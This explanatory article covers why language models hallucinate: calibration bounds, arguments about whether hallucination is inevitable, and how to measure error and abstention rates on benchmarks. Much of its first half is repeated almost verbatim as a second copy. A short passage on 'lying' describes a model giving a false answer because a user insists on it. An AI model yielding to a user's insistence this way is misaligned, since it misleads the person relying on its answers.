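# Reducing hallucination in language models, and how much effort goes into reliability

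## What a hallucination is and why language models produce them

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text, usually in reply to a question or an instruction. Its writing is fluent whether or not it is correct. A hallucination is a plausible statement by the model that is false or is not supported by a source it was given. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. When asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong. The differing answers suggest that the model had not simply stored a wrong title, since it would probably have repeated it.

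### Neighbouring kinds of error

Kalai and Vempala (2023) concede in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there is no agreement on exactly what counts as a hallucination. They separate open-domain errors, which are about the world, from closed-domain errors, where the output contains something that a supplied document does not support. The wrong dissertation title is an open-domain error. An invented figure in a summary is a closed-domain error, and a checker could in principle catch it by comparing the summary with the document. For that reason, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical argument that closed-domain errors must occur.

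Both categories have unclear boundaries. A citation with the right title and authors but a wrong middle name is technically false, and Kalai and Vempala put such minor variations in a grey area. If a summary says that a company has its headquarters in Paris, but the document never mentions the headquarters, the addition is unsupported even if it is true. This is an extrinsic hallucination, which the input cannot verify, while an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) takes both terms from earlier work.

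Lying is harder to classify. Kalai and Vempala, drawing on Evans and colleagues, allow that a model can be said to lie when it contradicts its own training data. If the training text names Canberra as the capital of Australia thousands of times, and the model answers "Sydney" after a user insists on it, the answer is false and, by this criterion, also a lie. Calling it a hallucination would hide the fact that the training data contained what the model needed to answer correctly.

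Reasoning slips involve questions that rules can settle, such as which of two numbers is larger. A biography with the right years of birth and death but the wrong age at death is a borderline case, because it contains a false statement about a person but the cause is a failed subtraction. Outdated facts were true when people wrote them, as when a model names a minister who left office a month after its training text ends. They are false now, so they fit the definition above, but training on newer text would correct them.

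### How a model learns from text

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this step across the whole corpus. To write, the model picks one token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

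Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole document, so a next-word predictor is also a probability distribution over complete texts. The same model can therefore be used to predict text or to write it. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that composes such sentences from scratch will nearly always state a falsehood, even if each word was a sensible prediction.

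Pretraining text also has no labels marking statements as true or false. OpenAI compares learning from it to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm will do well at naming a pet's birthday from its photograph, because birthdays follow no pattern. Spelling and bracket matching do follow patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow.

The second stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and often on judgements of which of two answers is better. A model can learn to decline questions at this stage. Pretraining does little to teach this because, as Kalai and Vempala remark, the writers of ordinary documents seldom stop partway through to admit that they don't know something.

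### Accuracy, abstention and calibration

When a question has a single right answer, a reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer, for example with "I don't know". Accuracy is the number of correct answers as a share of all questions asked. The error share is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. OpenAI reports these figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

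| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone the older model looks slightly better, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Calibration is easy to achieve without being useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

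Kalai and Vempala adapt calibration to systems that write statements. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the real distribution of text. Miscalibration is the distance, between 0 and 1, from the model's distribution to the real one averaged over each group of statements that the model generates with equal probability. Because any fact can be phrased in many ways, these probabilities apply to pieces of information, regardless of wording.

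Kalai and Vempala's theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* concerns only calibration in the sense of matching the distribution of the training text. The title sounds like a paradox if this is confused with calibration of confidence. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure can have excellent calibration of its confidence, but it is badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense because its output no longer matches the training distribution.

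Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on later work with Kalai and others, Vempala (2025) says a short calculation shows this for any local optimum of the pretraining objective. Roughly, if the model gave a group of statements too much probability overall, scaling down their probabilities together would improve its predictions, so the model would not yet be at a local optimum.

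Measurements mostly agree, but they bear on the theorem only indirectly because they measure confidence in answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all the pretrained models it tested, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers when they answered directly. Post-training could disrupt this calibration, and so could letting a pretrained model reason at length about mathematics before answering. Kalai and Vempala reprint curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same drift as overconfidence, reporting that post-training often improves task performance and can make a model more confident than its pretrained version.

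### The argument from facts seen once

Vempala's talk links how often a language model generates falsehoods to how well it can judge whether statements are true. Any language model can act as a judge if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as invalid otherwise. The judge is tested on a mixture of half true statements from the training distribution and half falsehoods picked at random. The theorem shows that the share of false statements the model generates is at least twice the judge's error rate, minus two corrections. One correction is small when valid statements are rare among all plausible ones, and the other is a form of miscalibration. So a calibrated model that cannot tell true from false when judging will also produce falsehoods when writing. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything avoids falsehoods, which the theorem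 allows because such a model is miscalibrated.

Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper gives a way to estimate how large the problem is for arbitrary facts, those that no rule settles. For example, suppose a corpus contains a million documents, each stating one person's birthday, and 200,000 of these birthdays appear in only one document. A document picked at random from the corpus then has a 20% chance of stating a birthday that no other document contains. A new document from the same source is in almost the same position, so about 20% of new documents will state a birthday that the corpus does not contain. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

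A calibrated model roughly reproduces those proportions. About 20% of the birthdays it writes will belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen. For these people it has no reason to prefer one date over another, so it will be right about once in 365 attempts, and about 19.9% of all its birthday statements will be false. The errors in this calculation all involve birthdays missing from the corpus, and the birthdays seen once matter because they indicate how many are missing.

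Kalai and Vempala's formal bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of documents, and s expresses how heavily falsehoods outnumber facts, with at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood. At 95% confidence, the last term is about half a percentage point for a million documents, while the term with s depends on the subject. A birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so that term is more than 16 percentage points, which cancels most of the 20%. The formal guarantee for birthdays is therefore much weaker than the average worked out above. For invented lunches or citations, there are far more possible falsehoods, so the term is close to zero and the bound is close to the share of facts seen once. The bound could not be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala describe a simple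 algorithm that is nearly calibrated and errs no more often than that share. It memorises the training facts and adds random unseen statements at exactly that rate.

The assumptions are strong:

- The documents come independently from a single source that does not change, and each states at most one fact.
- Everything in the training text is true.
- Falsehoods far outnumber facts.
- The model writes without a prompt.
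- Given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and the unseen statements have equal expected probability of turning up in new text.

The result depends most on the last of these, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity. Even birthdays violate it, since knowing a person's birthday rules out the other 364 dates. The paper offers a looser version with a weaker bound for such cases. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point to a further simplification in the framework, which treats as a "fact" whatever the source of the training text could produce and has no independent notion of truth. Kalai and Vempala expect prompts to increase hallucination in practice. They also say that the minimum rate might be lower for real documents, which each contain several connected facts.

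The bound's most useful feature is probably that it varies by type of fact. If half of all posts about who ate what and where appear only once, a calibrated model should get about half of such statements wrong. Titles of books and articles recur in bibliographies, CVs and indexes, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model must invent them, and they suggest limited model capacity as one other cause. Kalai's dissertation title seems closer to these titles, and his birthday closer to the facts about meals. If so, the argument explains the three wrong dates better than the three wrong titles.

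Direct tests have used small artificial settings. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns ran controlled simulations in which false output rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen exactly once in training. They then deliberately miscalibrated their models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This result fits the bound, which subtracts miscalibration and so allows a less calibrated model to make fewer errors. The bound doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because a model can also become miscalibrated by growing overconfident, without becoming more accurate.

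### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala say their result does not show that hallucination is inevitable. It covers only calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated but also less prone to falsehoods. Within the same framework, Das and Srivastava prove that even an uncalibrated model will, with high probability, sometimes hallucinate unless it puts no probability on statements outside its training data. If it spreads probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones.

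This assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is false wherever one fact is evidence for another. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that under this assumption a model would also almost never make a correct new statement. They instead assume a "frontier" of conjectures that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each conjecture has an even chance of being true, a model that states them would average one discovery per hallucination. In their experiments in materials science and regulatory genomics, training sets with more facts seen once led to more correct predictions of held-out results, so such facts are not simply a defect to remove from a corpus.

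Xu and colleagues make the broadest claim, that no computable model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Their proof lists models, at every stage of training, as the rows of a table, and every possible question as the columns. It then defines the correct answer to question one as something other than model one's answer, the correct answer to question two as something other than model two's answer, and so on. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a variant of the proof extends this to infinitely many questions. However, because the correct answers are defined to contradict the models, the proof shows only that no model can match every conceivable set of correct answers, not that a model must get a particular person's birthday wrong. The paper does name some concrete tasks that no program can do correctly in every case, such as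 deciding whether one formula of first-order logic follows from another.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its relevance. An infinite set of questions, such as all those longer than a million pages, can still be very unlikely to come up. They prove that a suitable training method with enough good data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily low. I would not rely on this result for arbitrary facts, because "enough" data then means that hardly any fact is missing, and in that case Kalai and Vempala's bound also falls towards zero.

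## What a hallucination is and why language models produce them

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text, usually in reply to a question or an instruction. Its writing is fluent whether or not it is correct. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by a source the model was given. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three different wrong dates for his birthday. The differing titles suggest that the chatbot had not simply stored a wrong one, because it would then probably have repeated that title.

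### Neighbouring kinds of error

Kalai and Vempala (2023) acknowledge in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there is no agreement on exactly what counts as a hallucination. They distinguish open-domain errors, which are about the world, from closed-domain errors, where the output contains something that a supplied document does not support. The wrong dissertation title is an open-domain error, while an invented figure in a summary is closed-domain. A checker could in principle catch the invented figure by comparing the summary with the document, so Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that closed-domain errors must occur.

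The boundaries of both categories are unclear. A citation that is correct except for an author's middle name is, strictly speaking, false, but Kalai and Vempala put such minor variations in a grey area. If a summary says that a company has its headquarters in Paris, but the document never mentions the headquarters, the claim is unsupported even if it is true. This is an extrinsic hallucination, which the input cannot verify, as opposed to an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the input. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) takes these terms from earlier work.

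Lying is harder to classify. Kalai and Vempala, drawing on Evans and colleagues, accept that a model can be said to lie when it contradicts its training data. Suppose Canberra appears in the training text as the capital of Australia thousands of times, and the model answers "Sydney" after a user insists on it. That answer is false and, by this criterion, also a lie. Calling it a hallucination would hide the fact that the model had the information to answer correctly.

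Reasoning slips are errors about things that rules can settle, such as which of two numbers is larger. A biography with the right years of birth and death but the wrong age at death is a borderline case, because the false statement is about a person but comes from a failed subtraction. A model can also state outdated facts, such as naming a minister who left office a month after its training text ends. The statement was true when people wrote it and is false now, so it fits the definition above, but newer training text would fix it.

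### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first of two stages in training a language model. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole corpus. To write, the model picks one token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

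Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole document. A next-word predictor therefore also defines a probability distribution over complete texts, so the same model can be used to predict words or to write. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone keyboard to make after "tuna", but a model that composes such sentences from scratch will nearly always state a falsehood, even if each word was a sensible prediction.

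Pretraining text also carries no labels marking statements as true or false. OpenAI compares this with sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm will do well at naming each pet's birthday from its photograph, because birthdays follow no pattern. Spelling and matching brackets do follow patterns, and errors in them disappear as models grow.

The second stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and often on judgements of which of two answers is better. A model can learn to decline a question at this stage. Pretraining does little to teach this because, as Kalai and Vempala remark, ordinary documents seldom stop partway through to say that the writer doesn't know.

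### Accuracy, abstention and calibration

When a question has a single right answer, a reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer, for example with "I don't know". Accuracy is the number of correct answers as a share of all questions asked. The error share is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. OpenAI reports these figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

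| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone the older model looks slightly better, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Calibration is easy to achieve without being useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

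Kalai and Vempala define calibration for a system that writes statements. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with any given probability have, on average, that same probability in the real distribution of text. Miscalibration is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's distribution and a version of the real one in which probabilities are averaged within each group of statements the model treats as equally likely. The definition applies to pieces of information, whatever their wording, since any fact can be phrased in many ways.

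The theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* concerns only calibration to the distribution of the training text. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure is badly calibrated in this sense, because its output no longer matches that distribution, but the calibration of its confidence can still be excellent. The title can sound paradoxical because the two senses of calibration are easy to confuse.

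Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on later work with Kalai and others, Vempala (2025) says a simple calculation shows this for any local optimum of the pretraining objective. Roughly, if the model gave a group of statements too much total probability, scaling down the whole group's probabilities would improve its predictions, so the model would not yet be at a local optimum.

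Measurements mostly agree, but they test the theorem only indirectly because they measure confidence in answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all the pretrained models it tested, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers when they answered directly. This calibration could break down after post-training, or when a pretrained model reasoned at length about mathematics before answering. Kalai and Vempala reprint curves showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes overconfidence after post-training, which often improves task performance but can leave a model more confident than its pretrained version.

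### The argument from facts seen once

Vempala's talk relates how often a language model generates false statements to how well it can judge whether statements are true. Any language model can serve as a judge if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as invalid otherwise. The judge is tested on a mixture of half true statements from the training distribution and half randomly chosen falsehoods. By the theorem, the share of false statements that the model generates is at least twice the judge's error rate, minus two corrections. The first correction is small when valid statements are rare among all plausible ones, and the second is a form of miscalibration. So a calibrated model that cannot tell true from false as a judge will also generate falsehoods. A model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I don't know" to everything, which the theorem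 allows because such a model is miscalibrated.

Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper gives a way to estimate how large the problem is for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule settles, such as birthdays. Suppose a corpus contains a million documents, each stating one person's birthday, and 200,000 of these birthdays appear in only one document. If one document is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus lacks its birthday. A new document from the same source is in almost the same position, so about 20% of new documents will state a birthday that the corpus does not contain. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

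A calibrated model roughly reproduces those proportions. About 20% of the birthdays it writes will belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen. For each of these people, it has no reason to prefer any of the 365 possible dates, so it will be right about once in 365 attempts, and about 19.9% of all its birthday statements will be false. These errors fall on birthdays missing from the corpus. The birthdays seen once matter because they show how many are missing.

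Kalai and Vempala's formal bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of documents, and s measures how far falsehoods outnumber facts, with at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood. At 95% confidence, the last term is about half a percentage point for a million documents. The term with s, at the same confidence, is more than 16 percentage points for birthdays, because each has only 364 wrong alternatives. That cancels most of the 20%, so the formal guarantee for birthdays is much weaker than the average above. For invented lunches or citations, which have vastly more possible falsehoods, the term is almost zero and the bound is close to the share of facts seen once. The bound could not be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala describe a crude algorithm that is nearly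 calibrated and errs no more often than that share. It memorises the training facts and adds random unseen statements at exactly that share.

The assumptions are strong:

- The documents come independently from a single source that does not change, and each states at most one fact.
- Everything in the training text is true.
- Falsehoods far outnumber facts.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- Given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and equally likely on average to turn up in new text.

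The result depends mostly on the last of these, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity. Even birthdays violate it, since one known date for a person rules out the other 364, and the paper offers a looser version with a weaker bound for such cases. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework also simplifies by treating as a "fact" whatever the source of the training text could produce, with no independent notion of truth. Kalai and Vempala think that prompts may make hallucination worse in practice. They also allow that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower for real documents, which each contain several facts.

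The bound varies by type of fact, which is probably its most useful feature. If half of all posts about who ate what and where appear only once, a calibrated model should get about half of such statements wrong. Titles of books and articles recur in bibliographies, CVs and indexes, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason that a model must invent them. They suggest limited model capacity as one other cause. Kalai's dissertation title seems likely to recur in the same way, while his birthday seems more likely to appear only once. If so, the argument explains the three wrong dates better than the three wrong titles.

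Direct tests have used small artificial settings. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns ran controlled simulations in which false output rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. They then deliberately miscalibrated their models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which in some cases halved the rate of hallucination. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration and so allows a miscalibrated model to make fewer errors. It doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because a model can also become miscalibrated by growing overconfident without becoming more accurate.

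### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala say their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because it covers only calibrated models and post-training can trade calibration for fewer falsehoods. Within the same framework, Das and Srivastava prove that even an uncalibrated model will, with high probability, sometimes hallucinate unless it puts no probability on statements outside its training data. If the model spreads probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones.

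This depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails wherever one fact is evidence for another. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this assumption, a model's new statements would almost never be correct. The paper instead assumes a "frontier" of conjectures that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each conjecture has an even chance of being true, a model that states them can expect one discovery per hallucination. In the paper's experiments in materials science and regulatory genomics, models whose training sets had more facts seen only once made more correct predictions of results that postdate their knowledge. A developer who removed such facts to reduce errors would therefore also lose some correct predictions.

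Xu and colleagues make the broadest claim, that no computable model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Their proof lists models, at every stage of training, as the rows of a table, and every possible question as the columns. It then defines the correct answer to question one as something other than model one's answer, the correct answer to question two as something other than model two's answer, and so on. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a variant of the construction makes each of them wrong on infinitely many questions. Because the proof defines the correct answers to contradict the models, it shows only that no model can match every conceivable set of correct answers, not that a model must misstate a birthday. The paper does name some concrete tasks that no program can do, such as deciding in every case whether one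 formula of first-order logic follows from another.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its relevance. An infinite set of questions, such as all those longer than a million pages, can have a tiny probability of coming up. They prove that a suitable training method with enough good data can make the probability of hallucination as low as one likes. This is less reassuring for arbitrary facts, because "enough" data there means that hardly any fact is missing, and in that case Kalai and Vempala's bound also falls towards zero.

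OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Vempala also sees no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate them. Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but such a model is useless, so the issue is how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that for some subjects, no program can answer every question that has a settled answer without ever erring. Suppose a program answered "yes" for every sentence that a standard formal theory of arithmetic proves and "no" for every sentence that it refutes, and could abstain on the rest. Its "yes" answers would then mark a computable boundary between the provable and the refutable sentences, and logicians proved decades ago that no such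 boundary exists. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some sentences that the theory does settle. Imamura presents this as a worst-case result with no bearing on how often real systems err, and it does not prevent a model from declining to guess a stranger's birthday.

Hallucination is therefore inevitable for a system that must answer every question, but not for one that may decline. The tradeoff is that a system that declines answers fewer questions, and current models don't decline often enough to avoid errors. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of the questions and still got 26% wrong. OpenAI attributes such guessing partly to tests that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

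## Measuring the hallucination rate before changing anything

OpenAI's figure of 26% wrong answers for gpt-5-thinking-mini comes from one set of questions and test conditions. The same model would have a different error rate on other questions or with a different prompt. A developer who wants fewer errors in a particular product therefore has to measure the error rate in that product before changing anything, because a later figure means little without an earlier one from the same test.

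### Setting up the test

Suppose an insurer wants a language model to answer customers' questions about its policies. Its testers should start by writing down what counts as an error. False statements do, but the testers must decide whether extrinsic hallucinations that happen to be true also count. They also need a rule for vague answers, such as "about a month" where the policy allows 28 days. If they make these decisions while reading the answers, they may be more lenient with the version they prefer.

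The questions should come from the intended use, ideally as a random sample from a log of what customers ask. Results from other subjects are a poor substitute, because model rankings vary by subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on hard factual questions in six fields. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall.

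Some customers will ask things that the policy documents don't answer, and the model should then say so. A test with only answerable questions can't show whether it does. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) uses ten questions for each of five situations. In one, the supplied text contains the answer. In the other four, the text is empty or lacks the answer, two sources contradict each other, the text is on the right topic but lacks the answer, or the user demands a confident reply to an unanswerable question. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered all ten questions with contradictory sources, five of the ten with a demanding user, and three of the ten with text that was merely on topic. Ten questions are too few for precise rates, but with differences this large, the overall hallucination rate can depend largely on the mix of questions.

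The mix of questions can also make a model that rarely answers look better than it is. Forty of Hintsanen's 50 questions call for abstention, and the paper's "accuracy" counts a correct abstention as a success. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would therefore score 80% for accuracy and 0% for hallucination. The insurer's testers can avoid this by keeping the share of unanswerable questions about the same as in real use, or by reporting results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

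Next, the testers hold the settings constant: the exact model version, the full prompt, any documents or search tools, the amount of reasoning allowed, and the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable token. Changing the prompt alone can make a large difference. When Hintsanen told GPT-3.5-turbo to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, hallucinated answers fell from 25 out of 50 to 3. If the insurer rewrote its prompt and switched models at the same time, its testers could not tell which change had helped.

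A grader, either a person or another model, then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or an abstention, preferably without being told which version produced it. People should regrade a random sample to find out how often the grader makes mistakes. The final report should give the number of answers in each category, because readers can calculate a rate from these counts but can't recover the counts from a single rate.

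### Three kinds of test

Published tests can save some of this work, but they measure different errors. The simplest kind, which includes SimpleQA, consists of short closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search or supplied documents. Short answers make grading fast and abstentions easy to recognise. But the insurer's customers will mostly get paragraphs, which can mix true and false claims.

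Claim-by-claim checking was designed for longer answers. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into small claims, checks each one against a reference and calculates the share that the reference supports. For example, "She was born in Leeds in 1931 and trained as a chemist" contains three claims, and a wrong year would make one of them false.

Even when most of a model's claims are true, most of its texts can contain an error. If 95% of claims are true and errors occur independently, only about 36% of texts with twenty claims are entirely correct. Real errors probably cluster in certain texts, so the share of entirely correct texts would be higher. A model can also raise its score by saying less, so testers should report both the number and the percentage of supported claims in each answer. The choice of reference matters too, because a checker will mark a true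 claim as unsupported if the reference omits it.

Faithfulness tests supply a document and check the answer against it, which makes them the closest match to the insurer's product. But not every test with a supplied document measures faithfulness, as shown by several examples in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company's version of Harvey's legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, does check faithfulness. It has 120 private tasks, and a panel of three models judges the work against the source documents. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

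MLCR-AA, a test on medical records, requires a complete answer with no claim that contradicts the record. This rule targets intrinsic hallucinations and may miss extrinsic ones. In GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, the judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but never the document. It can check whether the answer makes the required points, but it can't compare an extra sentence with the source. A model could therefore do well on GDP.pdf while adding unsupported details.

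### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, reports three easily confused measures. For the original version, software built on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics. It then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous, too easy or dependent on a particular source. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the revised question specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

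Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions are in English, that many sources come from English-speaking countries, and that GPT-5's wording could favour related models. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers, so models should make fewer errors on everyday questions than their scores here suggest.

The model gets no documents or tools. The prompt asks for the answer alone and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The measures are:

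accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The net score, which the original paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. The error share, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, is not among the three measures, but it equals the accuracy minus the net score.

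Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns against comparing scores across versions. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, up from the 43 shown in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in September, but this isn't evidence that the model improved.

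In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so the model answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions incorrectly. It failed to answer 32% of the questions correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 22 / 32 = 69%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 65% to 73%.

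Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is x, its error share is 0.11 × (1 − x), so x − 0.11 × (1 − x) = 0.54. Solving for x gives 0.65 / 1.11, or about 59% correct, which leaves about 5% wrong.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
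| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong answers | about 24% | about 7% |

Fable's rate of 69% means that when it fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one 69% of the time instead of abstaining, not that 69% of all its answers are false. On a hundred of these questions, Fable would give about nine more correct answers than Carbon and about seventeen more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and the net score counts one wrong answer as cancelling one correct answer.

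The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. It answered wrongly on 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 40%. If further training teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions on which it abstained, it will still get 20 wrong, but there will be only 30 questions it didn't get right, so its rate will rise to 67%.

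### When a low rate misleads

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the original version of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. It is a small model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its rate was this low because it hardly answered anything. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that it declined "the vast majority" of the questions and had a net score of −1. Together, the score and the rate imply that it got between 0% and 1% of the questions right and about 1% wrong. Even allowing for rounding, it gave a correct or wrong answer to at most about three questions in a hundred.

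Abstaining still made MiniCPM5-1B better than other models with fewer than two billion parameters, which scored between −70 and −89. A model with a net score of −85 must get at least 85% of the questions wrong. MiniCPM5-1B rarely answers factual questions, so it gives few false answers.

Its larger relative, MiniCPM5-2B, is a less extreme case. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the full set right, for a net score of −12 and a hallucination rate of 22%. About 20% of all its responses were therefore wrong, including about seven in ten of its attempted answers. Someone who saw only the 22% might conclude that the model was fairly trustworthy.

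Jackson and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. They considered this rare in practice because even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. About six months later, MiniCPM5-1B came close to always abstaining.

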